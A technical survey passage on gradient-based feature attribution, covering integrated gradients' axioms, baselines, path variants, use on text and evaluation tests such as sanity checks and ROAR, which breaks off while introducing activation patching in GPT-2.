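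The vanilla gradient violates sensitivity wherever the output is saturated. Linearity is useful in language models because the scores for the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", equal the difference between the scores for each logit.

Implementation invariance is the axiom that separates IG from DeepLIFT. The appendix of *Axiomatic Attribution* gives two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

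The networks f and g give the same output for every input. If x₁ is at least 1, both compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), and if it is smaller, both give 0. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Its results differ because DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of finite changes from layer to layer, and the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for such ratios.

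How much this matters depends on the question. Two training runs can reach the same function with different weights, and an explanation of that function should be the same for both. But someone who wants to know how one particular network computes its answer may prefer scores that differ between the two.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad also satisfies implementation invariance. No single axiom in the table is unique to IG, so the case for IG rests on their combination.

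### From cost sharing to uniqueness

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. In the saturated network, another path is to raise x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raise x₂. The output reaches 1 during the first move, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Moving x₂ first reverses the scores. The proof of completeness works for any such path, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the resulting attribution methods "path methods".

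*Axiomatic Attribution* made two claims about path methods. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. The first claim comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, a function gives the total cost of meeting several participants' demands, and that cost is divided among them. The Aumann–Shapley method, from 1974, charges each participant its demand times the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero. This is IG with a baseline of zero. Friedman proved a uniqueness theorem for cost sharing in 2004, and *Axiomatic Attribution* applied it to networks in a short remark without a new proof.

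*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's cost-sharing theorem does not carry over to deep networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when an input rises, and attribution scores can be negative, so the axioms allow methods that are ruled out in the economic setting.

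Integrating along a path that overshoots is one such method. Take f = x₁·x₂ and go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) by raising x₁ to 1, then raising x₂ to 1, then lowering x₁ back to 0.5. The second move adds 1 to the output, which is attributed to x₂. The third subtracts 0.5, which is attributed to x₁. The scores, −0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, sum to the change in output, 0.5, but x₁ has a negative score although raising it can never lower f. A path that moves each input in only one direction could not produce this result, and neither could an average of such paths, which is the kind of method Friedman's theorem describes.

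Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over one-directional paths. To prove this, they add a linear function steep enough to make the output non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and use linearity to remove the added part. They extend the result from smooth functions to networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, provided that the paths do not run along kinks. They also found the same error in two later uniqueness proofs, which the new axiom repairs.

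The repaired theorem still describes a large family of methods, including IG. Symmetry narrows this family less than the original paper claimed. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with showing that other single-path methods satisfying all the axioms are easy to construct, though none is as simple as IG. Averages over several paths can satisfy the axioms too. One example is the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched from baseline to actual value. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives x₁ the whole change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. Their stronger argument for IG is that it takes less computation, since a 100 × 100 image has 10,000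 pixels and following just one order of switching them takes 10,000 runs of the network. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* later gave further sets of axioms that single out IG, but they justify choosing it only if one accepts those axioms.

None of the axioms in the table requires stability. Like DeepLIFT, IG removes the jump that gradient × input makes when one input crosses a ReLU's threshold. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG scores can still jump in ReLU networks when several inputs are involved. With ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 0.99) gets scores of 1 and −0.99, and the input (0.99, 1) gets 0 and 0, although the output changes by only 0.01. They also bound how fast the scores change if the gradient changes smoothly.

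They also extend IG to internal neurons by computing how much of an image region's score flows through each neuron. This builds on an earlier method called conductance, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network.

### What counts as missing?

The axioms hold for any baseline, so they don't help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the network's score is near zero, so that the attributions describe the output itself instead of its difference from the baseline's score. They say the baseline should also contain no signal, and they suggest a black image for vision networks. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from it would partly describe the microscope.

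With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels zero attribution, as gradient × input does, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, IG therefore leaves out the black parts of a killer whale. A baseline of any other single colour gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour. Zero is not always a neutral value, as their medical example shows. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero, IG would attribute none of a patient's predicted risk to it.

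IG gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline, and a software default can obscure which colour that is. The code in Sankaran's notes calls IG from Captum, an attribution library, without specifying a baseline, so Captum uses zeros. After the code's preprocessing, zeros represent medium grey, not the black image the notes describe.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

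| Baseline | Assumption about a missing pixel | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | It is as far as possible from its real value | Contains much information about the original image |
| Blurred copy | It looks like its surroundings | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Every value is equally likely | May match some real pixels by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the image | It is close to its real value | May match some real pixels by chance |
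| Images from the training set | It has the value of some other photograph | Needs many samples |

For the last three rows, one can average over many baselines. The resulting method, expected gradients, comes from Erion and colleagues. Each sample draws a baseline x′ from a distribution D and a random position α between 0 and 1:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Each sample draws both x′ and α at random, so the sum converges more slowly than IG's does with the same number of gradients.

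Averaging changes which colour is invisible, but there may still be one. Suppose a single pixel has brightness x between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 − x, so darkness counts as evidence.

| Pixel | Black baseline | White baseline | Average over uniform baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grey (0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White (1) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The black pixel now gets a nonzero score, but the grey one gets zero. In a linear model, expected gradients equals IG with the average baseline, so a pixel of average colour can get a nonzero score only if the model is nonlinear. This may be a good tradeoff for photographs, since fewer objects are defined by being average grey than by being black.

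Sturmfels and colleagues show that, with a Gaussian baseline, the formula for expected gradients closely resembles that of SmoothGrad when SmoothGrad multiplies its gradients by the input. The two methods still measure different things. With noise centred on the image, and ignoring any clipping of the noise, the expected-gradients scores add up to the network's output minus its average output under the noise. In a linear model that difference is zero, and so is every score on average. For a single ReLU at x = −0.5 with σ = 1, expected gradients gives −0.20, while SmoothGrad's average gradient is 0.31.

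Sturmfels and colleagues tested baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test partly favors baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline. That seems right to me for images in general, but a particular question can determine the baseline. If the question is why a scan differs from a healthy one, for example, the baseline is a healthy scan.

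### Bending the path

Other methods keep the baseline and change the path. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) attribute noisy maps to gradients that accumulate along the straight line, where all pixels brighten together. Their path adapts to the network and reveals the least important pixels first. On a photograph of a flower pot, their map shows less noise outside the pot. Other variants gradually remove a blur, or use a diffusion model to keep the intermediate images close to realistic.

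Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue more generally against straight-line paths. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points and used (−0.5, −0.5) as the baseline. The network's output is nearly constant away from the border between the moons, so points deep inside one moon should get similar scores. But IG gave very different scores to some of these points, because their straight line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep region at the border. The scores still satisfied completeness, because a large positive score for one coordinate cancelled a large negative score for the other.

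Their geodesic IG therefore chooses a path that avoids steep gradients as far as possible. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, it beat the other methods they tested at finding pixels whose removal lowered the prediction. In one example with a black baseline, ordinary IG does not highlight the black jets, but geodesic IG does.

As with the jets, a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input can get a score only if the path changes it and then changes it back. Such a path is not one-directional, so it falls outside the family that Lundstrom and colleagues characterised, and it can assign a negative score to an input that never lowers the output. Guided IG and geodesic IG also lose linearity, because a weighted sum of two networks will usually have a different path from either of them.

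Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom that forbids cancellation by requiring the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. They claim that geodesic paths, and only those, satisfy it. But for the linear model f = x₁ − x₂ at (3, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is the same everywhere, so every path gives scores of 3 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 5 while the output changes by 1, so no path satisfies the axiom and the claim cannot hold in general. The axiom shouldn't always hold anyway, because a feature that counts against a prediction should have a negative score. The half-moon experiment is still good evidence that some of IG's cancellation comes from the path and not from the network.

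### Text

For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates, and Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They argued that training leaves unimportant words with short embeddings, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. They applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question needs. It sensibly identified "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer, but it also revealed that the classifier wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

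A vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "cat" corresponds to no token, whereas a dimmed photograph is still an image. The network never received such a vector in training, and nothing constrains its gradient there.

Normalisation layers add a numerical problem, which a one-number version of such a layer makes visible:

f(x) = x / √(x² + 0.000001)

The output is 0 at x = 0 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1, but nearly all of the rise happens before x reaches 0.01. A sum with 20 steps totals 0.0005, and even one with 1,000 steps totals only 0.51. A transformer's residual stream reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so checking that the scores add up matters more for language models than for the image networks on which IG became popular.

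Recent results with language models are mixed. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, scored the tokens of 1,000 passages per task, replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% with zero vectors, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The tasks were predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. They computed IG with 20 points. The table gives the average fall over the three fractions, and a larger fall is better. Replacing randomly chosen tokens gave falls between 0.18 and 0.42.

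| Model | Last word, IG | Last word, gradient × input | Translation, IG | Translation, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

IG takes about 20 times as much compute as gradient × input, but clearly beats it in only one of the twelve comparisons and clearly loses in six. The length of the plain gradient, which Liu and colleagues call Semantic Scope, also does better than IG in seven of them. Twenty points is the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, so numerical error may explain some of the losses, but a user who copies these common settings gets these results.

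*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to decide how to steer a model's behaviour, found IG more reliable than vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad on both language models and vision-language models. It did not compare IG with gradient × input, which takes less computation and which IG failed to beat in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) computed IG with 10 steps and held the attention weights constant, because this gave more plausible attributions. The scores were still usually concentrated on the most recent token, and the paper advises caution in using them.

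Some researchers change the path so that it passes near real words, beginning with Sanyal and Ren's discretized IG in 2021. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line between the baseline and the word, replaces each with a nearby word from the vocabulary, and then shifts some coordinates so that no coordinate reverses direction along the path. This shift moves the points away from the real words again. Even without it, a sentence in which every word has been replaced by a neighbour is hardly typical text.

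Enguehard's sequential IG moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real embedding and holds the rest of the sentence fixed, so the context stays realistic. But by completeness, a word's total attribution then equals the change in output from masking that word, which a single extra run of the network would also give. The method therefore has the same weakness as deletion, which gives both inputs of the saturated network a score of zero.

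Others look for a better baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists the mask token, the padding token and the mean of all embeddings among the candidates for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. Each baseline keeps the markers at the start and end of the text, so those markers score zero. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the padding token and adds up scores over whole segments of a model's reasoning. It takes absolute values first, on the grounds that a mistaken step with a negative score may still have led to the right answer. The sums then measure influence but no longer add up to the output.

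Inputs that combine text and images need a baseline for each. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) keeps the prompt template, replaces the user's words with padding tokens and the picture with a black image, and reports the shares of the attribution that go to the words and to the picture. Padding tokens and a black image represent missing input in different ways, so this split depends partly on how the model responds to each.

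*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which predict one next token at a time, as most language models do, have no suitable baseline because they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The paper instead uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask embedding means "no information at this position". This makes the mask embedding the best-founded baseline for text so far. However, the paper overstates its case when it describes the whole path from mask to token as states the model trained on. Training covers only the two endpoints, and the points between them don't correspond to any token.

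## How can one tell whether a saliency map is right?

Nobody can look up which pixels a network used for a prediction. When VGG-16 calls a dog behind a book a greyhound and Grad-CAM highlights the book, we can't tell from the picture alone whether the network or Grad-CAM is at fault. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. Some change the network and check that the map changes too, some delete the pixels a map marks, and a few build tasks in which the right answer is known. These tests rank the methods differently, and much of the disagreement comes from the tests rather than the methods.

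### Scrambling the network

An edge detector can turn a photograph into something much like a saliency map without access to any network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two tests to identify methods whose maps likewise don't depend on what the network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, so it gets over 95% of its training images right but does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of the properly trained network.

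The weight test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier divided into 17 blocks, and small networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the small networks. The paper compared maps by eye and with four measures: the rank correlation of the signed pixel scores; the rank correlation of their absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch; and a measure based on the direction of edges. High similarity counts against the method.

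| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stays close to that of guided backpropagation | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, and every measure except signed rank correlation stays high. Signed rank correlation drops to zero almost at once | Signs change, but the digit's shape stays visible |
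| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Guided backpropagation changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |

In the paper, the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and the two guided methods fail. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise counts only two methods as fully passing. Whether gradient × input and integrated gradients pass depends on the measure, and an example with four pixels can show why.

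Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them by the random gradients 0.3, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 gives scores of 0, 0, 0.3 and −0.5. A second random draw of −0.7, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.9 gives 0, 0, −0.2 and 0.9. If the signs are ignored, the two maps rank the pixels identically, because zero pixels always score zero and larger pixel values tend to give larger scores. With signs, the rank correlation is −1. Reversing every sign in the second draw would make it +1, and that draw is equally likely, so the correlation averages zero over many draws.

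According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients passes the randomization check when the scores keep their signs. This supports the scores more than the heatmaps people usually look at. Those heatmaps often show absolute values, so a reader could mistake a scrambled network's heatmap for a trained one's.

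### Does the test measure the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the task can decide the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond to the digit. The correct map for the trained network also marks the digit, so the two maps can agree even if the method works perfectly. The task confounds the comparison because it influences both the trained model and the images on which the method runs.

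They therefore built tasks where a trained and an untrained network should respond to different things:

- In the simplest, half the digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to say which ones.
- In another, some digits had a rectangle or an empty circle next to them. One network learned to name the digit and a second learned to name the added shape, each with an accuracy of 0.99.
- For photographs, they paired an object from one group of five classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon. Only the first group determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77.

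Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the object that mattered, while the maps of an untrained network marked both objects. So guided backpropagation can depend on training after all. The evidence is limited to example maps from two methods, with no similarity score. It is also compatible with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that many such maps ignore the later layers, since training on a new task also changes the early layers.

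Binder and colleagues also challenge the scrambling test, using a different measure. On three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation does worse than all three under the scrambling test.

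They trace part of the gap to SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, the factor is about 0.5 for a covariance of 0.5 and almost zero for a covariance of 0. A method that printed fresh random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may be a reward for being noisy.

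The other part is that some information survives the randomisation. If the lower layers of VGG-16 hardly respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays unimportant whatever the layers above them compute. In a ResNet, skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a correct map should hardly change either. They also prove a result for a single neuron with random weights that receives two groups with the same number of activations, one group at least five times as strong as the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 6%.

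Some of these researchers developed LRP, which does badly on the scrambling test, but the argument about noise is arithmetic and holds anyway. The argument about lower layers doesn't fully explain the results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* scrambles the network all the way to the bottom, and the guided backpropagation map still doesn't change, even though no trained layer is left to explain the similarity.

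Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond when the network changes, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether a map responds at all, never to rank methods that pass. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the test on a vision transformer and finds its maps more similar under Pearson correlation than under rank correlation.

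### Deleting pixels and training again

The obvious way to check a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the network fails, but the network may fail only because the altered images are unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* measures this effect with a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. Replacing 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the mean colour lowers its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reaches 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the first network and only a small part from lost information.

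The benchmark's test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the mean colour, and trains five networks from scratch at each level. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than random deletion does. The table gives the accuracy in percent (lower is better) with 90% of the pixels removed from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101).

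| Pixels removed by | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random choice | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest barely lowers accuracy on either dataset. The paper reports that the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients do worse than random choice at every removal level, but in its results guided backpropagation does slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels are removed.

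Signs also affect the results, because the rankings put the most negative scores last, even if a strongly negative pixel influenced the prediction more than a weakly positive one. When the benchmark squared the scores first, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation improved by about 8 points at the 90% level.

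A poor ROAR result doesn't prove that a map misdescribes the original network, because ROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If a classifier recognises dogs by the left eye, a correct map marks that eye, but a retrained network can learn to use the right one. The ROAR paper notes this problem for fully redundant features, where accuracy may not drop until all the copies are gone. The benchmark deletes different fractions of the pixels partly to catch such a drop. Redundancy should affect speckled maps most, since each deleted pixel has neighbours of nearly the same colour.

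Smooth maps have the opposite advantage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a variant called ROAD. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs on which retraining takes little compute, fit this. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a network kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggests that smoothness helped, and blurring the maps of its own method brought that method level with Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also puts Grad-CAM among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and integrated gradients among the poor performers, despite the axioms it satisfies.

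Scrambling tests that use SSIM therefore favour noisy maps, while ROAR favours smooth ones. This partly explains why the plain gradient does well on the scrambling tests and badly on ROAR.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, look for maps that change when they should stay the same. They add a constant m to every input and adjust the first layer's bias to cancel it, from b to b − w·m. Each neuron in the first layer then computes

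w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

so all later activations and the output are exactly as before. The gradient is the same too, because it depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active, and neither has changed.

A network with one input shows which other scores stay the same when the inputs shift. Let f(x) = 2x, and take a pixel of brightness 0.5, where black is 0. If all brightness values shift by −1, the pixel becomes −0.5, black becomes −1, and the network becomes 2x + 2 to compensate. The output is 1 in both cases.

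| Method | Original pixel | Shifted pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, 0-rule | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of black | 1 | 1 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST with a three-layer network, using pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. The shift did not affect the gradient or guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

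They then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. The checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients, even with the "black" baseline, a uniform image of the lowest pixel value. But applying the same shift to a black image produces a checkerboard. If they had used that as the baseline, x − x′ and all the gradients on the path would have stayed the same, and so would the scores. Integrated gradients therefore failed because the baseline no longer represented black, which can be fixed by encoding the baseline the same way as the data.

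### Small changes to the image

The plain gradient is robust to a shift of the whole encoding but sensitive to tiny changes in a single photograph. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed each pixel of 512 correctly classified ImageNet images by at most 8 on the usual scale of 255, and kept only changes that left the predicted class the same. They tested gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Even when the changes were random, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

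Deliberate attacks changed the maps much more. The attack adjusts the image step by step in the direction that changes the map most. Because the slope of a ReLU network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, Ghorbani and colleagues computed the attack on a copy with smooth activations and then applied it to the original. In one case the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but all three maps had moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, plausibly because it averages over many points.

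Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient at the altered image is correct there, and that it differs from the original image's gradient because the network itself changes so quickly from point to point. Their result is a problem for a doctor who reads a single heatmap as the reason for a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the method computed anything wrongly.

### What completeness cannot tell

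*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from attribution scores in general, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the model's output, or whether the model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added.

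One input is enough to see the idea. Compare two functions at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

- f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- g(x) rises with slope 2 to a height of 1.5 at x = 0.75, and then falls with slope −2. It also equals 1 at x = 1.

With a single input, completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, so the input scores 1 for both functions. Near x = 1, however, raising the input raises f and lowers g. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "the output will rise" with probability q. The answer is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for g. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin.

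Linearity extends the argument to many features. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. One can also bend that function between the baseline and the input to produce any chosen score, so a feature can score zero even when the output responds steeply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues give a practical example from a clinical-trial study, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

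The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around x, that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions like g, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks is. The natural objection is that the theorem describes a worst case, since it requires a user to do well on every model in the class, and a trained network may look nothing like g. Bilodeau and colleagues answer with an average-case result for polynomials and with experiments on eight standard datasets, where complete and linear methods also often failed.

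The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It does apply to questions about infinitesimally small changes. The plain gradient answers those exactly, but a complete and linear score can still mislead because it also depends on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from x. The theorem proves that a contribution score need not reveal sensitivity, but it doesn't rule out integrated gradients as a measure of contribution, which is what the method was designed for. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs to know what happens when a feature changes should change it and run the model again, as often as necessary.

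*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims that assigning one score to each feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Known answers and human readers

Synthetic data can supply the missing ground truth if everyone agrees on what counts as the correct answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular methods give the wrong answer, using an example with two features. Let Y be the quantity to predict, let X₂ be unrelated noise, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the noise and returns Y exactly. If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2. Gradient × input then gives X₁ a score of −2 and X₂ a score of 3, so the larger score goes to the feature that carries no information about Y.

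Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A medical model might need a patient's age only to correct a blood pressure reading, even if age has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor who saw age ranked as the most important feature would draw the wrong conclusion about the disease, and perhaps about the model. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP and the plain gradient among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. They also include pixel flipping, a deletion test that researchers use to evaluate the other methods.

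Whether this is an error depends on what one wants to know. If someone sets X₂ to 0 by hand and leaves X₁ alone, the model's output changes from 1 to −2, so the model uses X₂. But if X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it and the output stays at 1. An attribution score describes the model's arithmetic, which is enough for debugging it. Scientific discovery and decisions about treatment also require knowing how the data arose, which none of these methods takes into account.

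Human judgement is a poor substitute for ground truth, since crowd workers tended to prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's more accurate ones. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, people asked to use attributions to spot defective classifiers mostly failed, and relied on the classifiers' predictions instead.

### The evidence for each method

No method does well on every test, and some of the entries below depend on a measure with a known bias.

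| Method | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Responds to weights and labels; exact for tiny changes; unaffected by a constant shift | No better than random deletion in ROAR; unstable under small noise |
| SmoothGrad | Responds to labels; more stable than a single gradient | Often worse than a single gradient in ROAR |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Far ahead in ROAR | Give no direction of influence; ROAR favours smooth maps |
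| Guided backpropagation | Marks the right object in two-object tasks; predicts the effect of blurring patches well | Map survives complete scrambling of the weights |
| Grad-CAM | Responds to weights, labels and class; among the best in ROAR on CIFAR-10 | Coarse; can mark regions the network did not use |
| LRP | Predicts the effect of blurring patches well; did best on synthetic pictures with known answers | Results depend on the rules; the 0-rule changes with the pixel encoding |
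| Integrated gradients | Scores add up to the change from the baseline; harder to attack than the gradient or DeepLIFT | Poor in ROAR; cannot in general tell whether raising a feature raises the output |

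## How does attribution patching apply gradients inside a language model?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, so researchers don't have to run that experiment thousands of times. In activation patching, they replace the activation of one part of a language model with another activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changes. They can therefore test an attribution patching score by running the experiment on that part, whereas a saliency map rarely has a known correct answer to check against.

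### Two prompts and a measure

The best-known test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a carton of juice to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads carry that information to the last position, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

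Patching requires two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt changes its second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts are English sentences in which the next word should be a name, so the parts of the model that detect English or predict a name behave much the same on both, while the parts that determine which name comes next behave differently.

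The usual measure for this task is the logit difference:

M = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

M is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", and negative in the opposite case. A component that raises both names' logits equally leaves M unchanged. M is also nearly linear in the final residual stream, whereas a probability saturates near 0 and 1.

The logit difference, M, can also mislead. Suppose M is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that just breaks the model moves M to about 0, which looks like half the effect of swapping the whole prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore advise checking the two logits separately, although they trust the logit difference more than any other single measure.

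With the prompts and the measure fixed, activation patching goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record M.
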